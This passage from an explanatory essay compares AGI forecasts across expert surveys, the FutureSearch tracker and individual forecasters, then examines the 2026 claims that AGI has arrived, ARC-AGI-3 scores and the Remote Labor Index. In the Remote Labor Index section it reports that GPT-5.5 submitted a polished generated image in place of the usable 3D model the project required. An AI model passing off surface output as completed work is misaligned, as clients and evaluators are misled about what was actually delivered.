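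Nobody could test a system in every office occupation, so the institute asked about an event it could observe. Respondents first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this, assuming it happens. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047. The institute reported no AGI date for the public.

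The 2050 date is easy to misquote, because it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel won't agree this century. Including it gives

$$0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4,$$

so the experts' answers imply about a 40% chance by 2050. Reaching 50% overall takes a conditional probability of $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. That puts the ordinary median forecast at around 2057. This is only approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person, but it is a better number to set beside the dates from AI Impacts.

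Another puzzle is that LEAP's experts gave a later date than the 2042 of AI Impacts' respondents, even though they answered about 16 months later and had seen much better AI. LEAP's condition looks easier to meet than HLMI in almost every way, since it leaves out physical work, lets the system fail at a tenth of the tasks and allows it to cost more than a person. A machine that did every task better and more cheaply than human workers would also meet LEAP's condition once it was on sale and the panel had noticed it.

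Some of the difference may come from how each organisation combines answers. AI Impacts averages everyone's probability curves, while LEAP reports the median panellist. LEAP's wording also makes people think about occupations and requires success in every one, which may lead to later dates, as it seems to with FAOL. A panel might also take years to agree that AGI exists after some of its members are convinced. The sizes of these effects are unknown, and the two organisations surveyed different experts, so nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the definition.

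The institute also described its AGI question in two ways. A footnote to its summary requires the system to beat "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. A machine better than 95% of lawyers would meet the main text's standard but not the footnote's. Anyone who copied the footnote would therefore attach the 2050 date to a harder achievement than the one in the main text.

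Despite its title, the institute's post *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a change in forecasts of how large AI's impact will be by 2040. Panellists first gave these forecasts in summer 2025, using a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Nine months later, the average among experts who answered both times had risen from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. Most people (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

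Experts' answers to the two questions suggest that they think AI could have a huge impact without becoming AGI. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI will reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, but their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% of 25%). The first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the date experts give for AGI may not be a good estimate of when they expect AI to change the world as much as farming did.

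### Reporting a share of votes as a probability

A panel's judgement is a sensible substitute for an agreed test, but using one caused a reporting problem in LEAP's first wave. The institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked respondents what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement, first reported this as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

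As Bouchard pointed out, a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Bouchard also gives the example of asking what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a volcano has erupted. The only sensible answers are close to 0% or close to 100%, and neither shows how likely the eruption is.

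Let $p$ be an expert's probability that progress really will be rapid. Suppose the expert thinks a share $a$ of the panel will choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and a share $b$ will choose it by mistake, or from a different reading, if it doesn't. The share the expert should expect is

$$s = pa + (1-p)b.$$

If $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 20%, an answer of 23% means $p$ is about 4%. If $a$ is 70% and $b$ is 5%, the same answer means $p$ is about 28%. The answer generally equals $p$ only if the expert trusts the whole panel to judge correctly, so that $a$ is 100% and $b$ is zero. LEAP didn't ask the experts for $a$ or $b$, so we can't calculate their $p$ from the 23%.

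Murphy, who co-wrote the report, at first defended presenting the results as probabilities. He argued that the panel's eventual verdict stands in for a fact that nobody can measure directly, and that asking people to predict the verdict lets the institute reward accurate forecasters. Those are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't make the answer a probability. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement, which now give the figure as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario, 23%. Wave 8's AGI question avoids the problem by asking for the probability that more than half the panel will agree, so the 80% is a probability, though of a verdict rather than of the technology itself.

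The two sides didn't reach agreement on Bouchard's original complaint, which was about the choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents could not choose a scenario in which AI stagnates. Bouchard argued that calling this much progress "slow" would lead people to expect more progress.

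Murphy answered that anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario describes could still choose it as the best match, and that some people thought AI had already reached it. Another commenter found this hard to believe. If respondents disagree about whether a scenario describes the present, their forecasts for 2030 will reflect that disagreement as well as their views about progress. Murphy also acknowledged that framing effects are always present to some degree, and said that LEAP was running its own tests for them. Measuring the effect of this set of scenarios would require giving a random half of the panel a different set.

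### Who answers

The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a survey in which the median forecast for HLMI was 2030. The group ran the survey with AI Digest, inviting people to predict AI progress during 2025. The survey defined HLMI as "AIs being better than humans at every cognitive task". Unlike AI Impacts' definition of HLMI, this leaves out physical work and cost, so it is easier to meet and should have an earlier date.

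The comparison with LEAP is more telling. Both definitions cover only mental work, but the AI Futures Project's requires every cognitive task, while LEAP's lets a system fail at 10% of the tasks in each occupation. LEAP also limits cost and requires a product that people can buy, but it would be odd if those conditions took twenty years to meet once AI could do everything else. The gap between 2030 and 2050 probably has more to do with who answered than with the definitions. People who volunteer to spend an evening forecasting AI benchmarks are likely to follow the field closely and expect a lot from it, whereas LEAP recruited its experts from several professions.

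Different groups give different dates even when they answer identical questions. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of AI Impacts' survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America. In LEAP's eighth wave, the institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. These medians span nine years, even though the question was much more precise than any definition of AGI.

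Where experts work may also affect their dates. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those at universities were more sceptical about explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. This might be because company researchers see new models before anyone else, or because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join a company working towards it. AI Impacts' latest sample probably has too few researchers from these companies, so its 2042 date may be later than a more balanced sample would give.

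In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, more than a fifth of researchers said that AGI already exists. The poll used a far looser definition than LEAP and surveyed a different population. Even under that definition, according to Playtech, 52.4% thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. The looser wording must account for some of the gap between the poll's results and LEAP's date of 2050, but without a common question there is no way to tell how much.

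Predictions for 2025 do not settle which group to believe. The AI Futures Project scored 413 people's predictions for that year. As a group, they were about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much attention the public would pay to AI. The AI Futures Project wrote that this "would naively indicate" that AI is on track for HLMI in 2030, but people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as people who expected it later. One year of accurate benchmark forecasts therefore gives no reason to prefer the earlier date, even among people using the same definition.

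## Whose forecasts fit under one definition: the FutureSearch tracker

In April 2026 FutureSearch put fifteen sets of published forecasts on one chart and applied the tracker definition to all of them. It plotted their medians, with approximate confidence intervals, at four points in time: about 2023, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026.

Thirteen of the entries are individuals. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis run AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario. The others are Yoshua Bengio, Tamay Besiroglu, Ajeya Cotra, Ege Erdil, Ryan Greenblatt, Nikola Jurkovic, Benjamin Todd and Peter Wildeford. The remaining two entries are the community on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and FutureSearch itself.

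The tracker includes only forecasters who have made at least two precise forecasts, with confidence intervals, under a definition close enough to its own. This excludes most of the famous people in AI, who, according to FutureSearch, don't usually make specific predictions or update them. It also excludes predictions that don't define AGI, such as "AGI 2027", the last item in the October 2026 list of predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report*. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?") that the report grades its own predictions every year but gave no definition to grade this one by.

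FutureSearch found that most forecasters moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025, with a few exceptions such as Besiroglu. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved later, and only Todd moved earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier, including the post's author. FutureSearch loosely matched the first period to ChatGPT's release, the second to news about xAI, Meta and Google's Gemini, and the third to news about Anthropic.

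The post ends with a puzzle about these swings. A forecaster who reasons well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next update, and the author felt able to. If $A$ is "AGI arrives by 2030" and $e$ stands for each thing the forecaster might learn next year, then today's probability should already be the average of next year's possible probabilities:

$$P(A) = \sum_e P(e)\,P(A \mid e).$$

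Someone who expects to be more confident next year should be more confident now. The author took that expectation as a reason to update immediately, so even FutureSearch's own April date may have been later than its author really believed.

The rule doesn't quite apply to medians, because a median can move later even if the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived. Their median is always about 6.6 years away, so each year without AGI moves it a year later. This may explain some of the movement in 2025, but not all of it, because Kokotajlo's median moved by more than three years between January 2025 and January 2026.

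### What each forecaster was predicting

FutureSearch remarked that the definition was "a bit of a stretch" for some forecasters, without saying which ones. The definitions behind the forecasts give a better idea of who they are.

Metaculus has the most detailed definition. Manifold, another forecasting site, reprints the conditions in its copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. A single system must pass a two-hour Turing test that uses text, images and audio, with judges who try hard to expose it. It must average at least 90% on a large set of exam-style questions, with at least 75% in every subject. It must solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari Formula One car from written instructions.

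80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers charity, considers this definition too strict because robotics lags behind, so machines might do every accountant's job and still be unable to handle the tiny car parts. It also considers the definition too lax because it doesn't require a machine to work on its own for weeks or have an original scientific idea. A system could therefore meet all four conditions and be unable to do most remote jobs. *Forecasting AGI*, a comparison of prediction markets, also treats the question as only a rough proxy for AGI.

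According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland now use "AGI" to mean top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which must match the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The tracker's definition covers only most cognitive labour and doesn't mention experts, but unlike the definition of TED-AI, it requires machines to be faster and cheaper.

Anthropic, Amodei's company, avoids the word AGI and writes about "powerful AI", which in 2025 it expected by late 2026 or early 2027. It described this AI as matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes further requirements that the AI can use every interface available to a person doing digital work, reason through tasks that take hours, days or even weeks, and "interface with the physical world". The last requirement might mean having a robot body or only controlling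 laboratory equipment remotely.

Amodei also doesn't fit neatly under the rule about precise forecasts. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* found it unclear what probability the company was assigning to its prediction. Some statements, such as "we expect", sound like more than 50%, but others are harder to interpret. The probability matters for a chart of medians because if Amodei saw a 30% chance of AGI by early 2027, his median was later.

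Hassabis's definition is the most demanding of the five because it includes every mental ability and the physical skill of elite athletes. He could expect machines to take over most desk work well before they met that definition.

Erdil is at the other end of the range. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, published by the research institute Epoch AI, his colleague Matthew Barnett described Erdil and himself as the institute's bearish and bullish poles. In November 2023, Erdil joined Kokotajlo and Cotra in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, where all three estimated when 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote would be automatable. That threshold covers similar work to the tracker's definition but requires machines to be able to do much more of it.

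FutureSearch's own forecast may not match its definition either. Its *AI 2027 Update*, a post from April 2026, moved the company's date from 2032 to 2031, but that date was for a "superhuman coder", which the company used as a proxy for AGI. A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the best engineer at an AGI company does, much faster and more cheaply. Such a system could exist before machines can do most legal or administrative work.

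| Forecast | How much it must do | Compared with | Physical demands | Speed or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker definition | Most cognitive labour | "Humans" | None | Both |
| Metaculus | Four specified tests | Fixed scores and human judges | Robot assembles a model car | Neither |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland (TED-AI) | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top experts | None | Neither |
| Amodei ("powerful AI") | Most disciplines, and long digital tasks | Nobel Prize winners | Some contact with the physical world | Not specified |
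| Hassabis | Every human cognitive capability | The greatest scientists and artists | Skill of elite athletes | Not specified |
| Erdil (2023) | 99% of fully remote jobs | People in those jobs | None | Not specified |
| FutureSearch (April 2026) | All coding at an AGI company | Its best engineer | None | Both |

None of these definitions matches the tracker's, but it is sometimes clear whether the mismatch makes a date too early or too late. TED-AI requires more breadth and quality than the tracker definition, so if Kokotajlo and Lifland expect such machines to be fast and affordable, their dates under the tracker definition should be earlier than the ones they published. Hassabis's date would probably also be earlier, by a wider margin. FutureSearch's coder is narrower than the tracker definition, so its date is probably too early. The Metaculus date could be too early or too late.

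### Comparing people and comparing years

If someone on the chart has a date of 2029 and someone else has 2033, they may disagree about AI or they may be predicting different things. Let $b_i$ be the date that person $i$ would give under the tracker definition, and let $d_i$ be the number of years that their own definition adds or subtracts. The chart shows $b_i + d_i$, so the gap between two people is

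$$(b_i - b_j) + (d_i - d_j),$$

and nothing on the chart separates the two parts. But if one person keeps the same definition from one forecast to the next, $d_i$ is the same both times and drops out:

$$(b_i^{\text{new}} + d_i) - (b_i^{\text{old}} + d_i) = b_i^{\text{new}} - b_i^{\text{old}}.$$

Nearly all of FutureSearch's findings are about changes over time, so the loose matching of forecasts to one definition affects them less than it affects the spread of dates. If a forecast is mismatched by the same amount each time, readers can still see whether that forecaster's dates have moved, but comparisons with other forecasters can be misleading.

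Metaculus is a good example because its community keeps updating its forecast for one question with written conditions. The conditions have changed since the question opened in 2020, because they now mention a model car from about 2021, but the same four tests were in place by early 2025. The median was 2031 in December 2024, according to 80,000 Hours. It was July 2032 in an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). By the end of October it had reached June 2033, according to the page of a related question by Anthony (2020), and in March 2026 it was back to September 2032, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki. This agrees with FutureSearch's account that forecasts moved later in 2025 and partly moved back in 2026. Someone who thinks the model car is a poor test can still accept that the community changed its mind, although a few of its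 members will also have changed.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the past medians of two other entries. Lifland's median was 2038 in January 2024, fell to 2031 by April 2025, and rose to 2035 by November 2025. In April 2026 the project reported a shift of about 1.5 years earlier, which puts his median at about mid-2033. These figures match all three of FutureSearch's periods.

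Kokotajlo's forecasts moved differently. His median was already 2027 in 2023. It moved to 2028 in early 2025 and to the end of 2030 by January 2026, then back to about mid-2029. In April 2026 his date was still early compared with other forecasters', but about two years later than in 2023. A summary that says "most people" moved their dates earlier before 2025 leaves this out.

Kokotajlo and Lifland work together, use the same model of AI progress and define AGI in the same words, yet their forecasts in April 2026 were about four years apart. That gap must come almost entirely from different beliefs, so it would be a mistake to attribute every disagreement on the chart to definitions.

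### When one person's definition changes

Comparing a person's forecasts over time fails if they have started predicting something else. Kokotajlo's older forecasts are an extreme case. His 2018 answer to a Metaculus question about machines matching human intelligence suggests a median of about 2070. Early in 2020 he gave a 40% chance of HLMI by 2040, which suggests a median of about 2050. That November he gave about a 50% chance of a "point of no return" by 2030. Humanity could pass such a point before machines could do everything people can, so some of the shift from 2050 to 2030 may have come from the change in what he was predicting.

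Kokotajlo's definition changed less within the period the tracker covers, from AI that could do 99% of remote jobs in his November 2023 forecast to TED-AI in those of 2026. The change probably made little difference to his dates, since three months after giving 2027 for remote jobs, he gave a 50% chance of AGI in about three years. A forecaster who expected slower progress might have put years between the two milestones.

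In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the host asked why superhuman AI would arrive as soon as 2027. Lifland first asked whether that meant AI better than the top human at every task, because the answer depended on the milestone. He then recalled that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median for AGI, or maybe for superintelligence, but thought the superintelligence date might have been 2030.

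A proxy can also mislead when its definition stays fixed, because the time between the two milestones can change. In April 2025 Lifland expected a superhuman coder in 2030 and AGI a year later. By January 2026 he expected an Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, in early 2032 and AGI in January 2035, so the gap had grown from one year to about three. Anyone who used his coder dates to track AGI would have seen his forecast move about two years later, when his AGI forecast had moved almost four.

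A forecast also depends on what the forecaster assumes about the rest of the world. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project announced in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The project's earlier documents had implied that its dates allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had not been allowing for them.

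A forecaster who had allowed for a slowdown would now give an earlier median without having learned anything about AI. FutureSearch's chart ends in April, so it is unaffected, but anyone who adds the August dates to it may mistake such a shift for a change in the forecaster's views about AI.

Confusing the most likely year with the median can have the same effect. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the most likely year comes before the median, the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 50%. *AI 2027* set its scenario in one of the years it considered most likely for AGI. The AI Futures Project complained that several newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The Independent*, had compared that year with a more recent output of its model, and so exaggerated how much later its forecasts had become. FutureSearch's chart has the advantage of plotting medians throughout.

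### Few forecasters or loose matching

The chart has fifteen entries because FutureSearch accepted definitions that approximately matched its own. Given the definitions above, requiring its exact wording would have excluded everyone else in the table, and perhaps FutureSearch too.

The 2023 LessWrong discussion was a strict comparison because all three forecasters gave a median for the same event, 99% of fully remote jobs becoming automatable. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40. Differences in wording can't explain that 36-year spread, and the three could argue about AI without first settling on a definition. But the comparison covered only three people on one date, and it didn't include the views of Hassabis or Bengio.

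Groups that share a definition can also disagree by more than a decade. 80,000 Hours compares two groups of skilled forecasters who both used the Metaculus conditions, including the model car. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave AGI a 25% chance by about 2047. In 2023, Samotsvety, a forecasting team with much more interest in AI, gave it a 28% chance by 2030. Some of the difference comes from ChatGPT, which was released between the two forecasts. In 2022, Samotsvety itself had expected AGI to come later.

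Dropping the robotics condition may have a smaller effect. *Forecasting AGI* compared Metaculus with a Manifold market that asked when AI could in theory perform any intellectual task a human can. In early 2025, Manifold traders gave this about an even chance of happening before 2028, while the Metaculus median was mid-2030. The Metaculus date is two or three years later, as one would expect if physical skill takes longer. But different people use the two sites, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the wording alone.

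Whether a match is close enough therefore depends on which forecasts are being compared. A difference in definition that shifts a date by three years hardly matters if Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts are decades apart, but it could reverse the order of Kokotajlo's and Amodei's if those are two years apart. The tracker can show who expects AGI soon and who doesn't, but a ranking of the people in the middle of the chart means little.

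A tracker can include just as many forecasters and lose less information by printing each person's own definition beside their dates and marking whether it is stricter or looser than the shared one. Asking every forecaster for a date under the shared wording would be better still, but that would turn the collection into a small survey, and some of the busiest people would probably not answer. It also wouldn't fix the older forecasts, since nobody can reliably say in 2026 what date they would have given in 2023 for a question they hadn't seen.

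### Who publishes and updates a forecast

The fifteen forecasts wouldn't represent expert opinion even if they had all used the same words. Someone who expects AGI in 2100 has little reason to publish a new date every few months, so a rule that requires updates favours people who think it may be close. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, two prominent sceptics, aren't on the chart. In the same spring, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050, which is beyond the end of the tracker's axis.

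The finding that everyone who updated their forecast in early 2026 moved it earlier has a similar weakness. People who saw no reason to change their forecasts may not have published anything. If so, the chart can't show how many there were.

Lifland used to correct for this sort of selection. In 2021, when his median was 2060, he assumed that people interested in AI and AI safety were selected for expecting AGI soon, and he discounted their views. By mid-2024 his median had fallen to 2035. He no longer remembered exactly why, but thought it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people who expected AGI sooner.

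The forecasters on the chart also influence one another directly. Kokotajlo moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic. In August 2026 he set one of his model's inputs partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt. FutureSearch worked on the timelines forecast published with AI 2027, and its chief executive, Dan Schwarz, had been chief technology officer at Metaculus, according to FutureSearch's staff page. Forecasters should learn from each other, but this makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

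A standard formula gives a sense of how much weaker. If $n$ forecasts are equally reliable and the correlation between any two of their errors is $\rho$, their average is about as informative as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasts. For fifteen forecasts and a correlation of 0.5, that is 15/8, or slightly fewer than two. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is probably high for early 2026, when the forecasters were all reacting to the same new models. Kokotajlo, Lifland and FutureSearch had all relied heavily on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete.

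These forecasters are unusual but not necessarily worse than others, and FutureSearch preferred to learn from them because it thought they had the best track records. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) supports this to some extent. Todd compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

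Todd is on the tracker too, and includes his mistakes. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September 2026. Researchers who publish at the main AI conferences, a much more representative group, had made worse forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024 their median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026.

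These results are a reason to take the tracker's forecasters seriously about the next year or two. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because a person can predict test scores well and still misjudge how much of a job the tests leave out. The tracker's dates may also be too late already. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again after a new METR report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi considered superintelligence that fully automates AI research a substantial possibility in 2027, though he thought it less likely than the project did. He also noted that people's timelines were for different things, and that careful forecasters would specify what theirs were for.

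## The claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang of Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived. Four months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had forecast AGI for 2050. Some of that gap must come from differing definitions, because the systems of late 2026 meet some and clearly fail others.

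### What Huang and Brockman said

Huang had already said on Lex Fridman's podcast in the spring that AGI existed. According to R&D World, he was picturing an AI agent whose app catches on, reaches a value of a billion dollars and soon fades. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero, so his idea of AGI at the time didn't require the ability to build a company like his own.

When Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declared in September that AGI had arrived, he gave no definition. His post credited Astra, which had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. He also promised 400,000 more chips. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day. Huang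 has an interest in the claim because Nvidia sells the chips, but that doesn't make it false. Investors seem to have been indifferent, since Roytburg's headline offered an explanation of why the market didn't care.

Brockman was more careful. In the spring he had said he was "70 to 80% there". He expected that within a couple of years AGI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. By September he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met their own definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, conducted before the launch, he called AGI "this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thought one of three models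 would cross most people's threshold: the previous model, Astra or the next one.

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions". But critics can change definitions too. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out that Marcus helped write the hundred-point ability definition of 2025, then moved the debate to ten tasks from a bet he had made. Forrester thinks several of those tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

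### What used to depend on the word

A few years earlier, a claim like Brockman's could have had legal consequences, because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Their 2023 agreement reportedly set a $100 billion profit threshold for AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

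A profit threshold depends on prices, competition and subscriber numbers, while a panel of experts could ignore these and look at what the system does. The experts would still have needed a definition of AGI, and a panel that included both Hassabis and Agüera y Arcas might never have agreed on one.

The word now seems to have lost this role. The Stratechery interviewer told Brockman that AGI was "finally, I think, out of your Microsoft agreement", and Brockman didn't correct him. If that is right, Brockman could welcome people to the AGI era without changing what either company owed the other. His statement would then have been easier to make, and would be weaker evidence of what OpenAI would defend before a panel.

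### One test with two scores

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, checked the claims a week after Astra's release. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The society therefore compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, including Turing's imitation game, Nilsson's employment test and Wozniak's coffee test.

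The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which asks whether a machine can originate something its designers cannot explain. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence either.

Within days of the two statements, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. The discovery therefore doesn't count towards Astra under a definition that requires a single system to have every ability, but it could under OpenAI's charter, which uses the plural "systems".

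The most striking result was on ARC-AGI-3, which continues Chollet's puzzle tests with unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the difference comes from what the model can remember between moves.

In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. In the other set-up, OpenAI's own software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

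The gap is widest when Astra does little reasoning before it acts. The table gives ARC Prize's results and the cost of running the test at three reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's software |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |

The standard set-up was also more expensive, probably because the model had to redo reasoning it had already done. In the games that Astra solved in both set-ups, OpenAI's software roughly halved the number of tokens (chunks of text) that the model read and wrote.

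ARC Prize treats the two scores as measures of different things. The standard set-up, which produced the 62.7%, compares models on equal terms, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The 99.9% shows what a customer would get, since customers can use OpenAI's software too. A forecaster interested in jobs therefore has good reason to prefer the higher score, while someone who wants to know what the model can do by itself may prefer the lower one.

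Comparing the higher score with other companies' scores is more misleading. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts 99.9% for Astra next to 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and mentions Astra's changed settings in a footnote. But NVIDIA reports that its own agent software raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, so most of the apparent difference between the two models may come from the software around them. A definition of AGI that refers to "a system" should specify whether the system includes that software.

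### How much paid work can AI do?

The best evidence for a labour definition comes from giving AI systems jobs that somebody paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects by Upwork freelancers, including animated advertisements, floor plans, data analysis and jewellery design. The AI gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. A project counts as automated if a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

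In October 2025 the best system completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, and on 10 November its successor, Fable 5.2, led the ranking with 41.3%, according to the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). Astra, the model that prompted the September claims, was third with 20.8%. Brockman said in the spring that he expected AGI to handle almost any intellectual task on a computer. Astra's result is hard to reconcile with that description, since it failed about four out of five projects that people do entirely on a computer.

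The rise since 2025 is still remarkable, though some of it came from better testing conditions. The original tests limited spending to $30 a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the testers had added a second AI that criticised the first one's work until it improved. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defends these changes as closer to how people use the models. That seems a reasonable defence for a forecast of what AI could do.

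Three people judge each project in the Index, and they need to open the files. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was shapeless. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge instead, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.25% that people had passed.

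Speed and cost get much less attention. An AI has up to 24 hours for each project, but it doesn't have to beat the freelancer's time, which was under 11.5 hours for half the projects. It doesn't have to be cheaper either. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, from the company that co-develops the test, describes a separate measure of cost savings, which counts a failed project as saving nothing. But a client who paid for the failed attempt would have lost money. If Fable 5.2 had a $150 limit like Fable 5's and used all of it every time, the cost per accepted project would be

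$$\frac{\$150}{0.413} \approx \$363,$$

compared with a median price of $200 for the freelancers. Most attempts probably cost less than the limit, so $363 is the worst case. Even so, it leaves out the client's time spent finding out which four in ten are good.

The 41.3% is also a share of projects, not of their total value. The 240 projects were worth $143,991, but half of them cost $200 or less, so the cheaper half was worth at most $24,000. A system that could do only that half would score 50% and earn at most 17% of the fees.

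The projects aren't a fair sample of cognitive labour, either. They come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and exclude work that involves dealing with the client, such as customer service and tutoring, and work whose results take months to judge. The Center for AI Safety says the score is doubling every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and cheaper than people. That doubling rate fits the figures since October 2025, but it has to slow because two more doublings would take the score past 100%. Even if AI completed the remaining projects, that would be little evidence that it could do the excluded work.

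OpenAI has its own test of professional work, GDPval. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* found that GDPval and the Index gave very different results on how much remote work AI could do, because their tasks and context differed. GDPval also uses human experts to judge quality, and its main score excludes speed and cost, which are calculated separately. The score tables in OpenAI's announcement of Astra don't include GDPval, so it can't settle whether Astra meets the charter's definition.

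The tables do include other tests of office work. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for OpenAI's previous model, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs and gives credit for partly finished tasks. The OSWorld tasks took Astra about 40 minutes each, down from 75 for the previous model. This speedup is relative to an earlier model, whereas the tracker definition requires a comparison with people.

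### Long tasks and actual use

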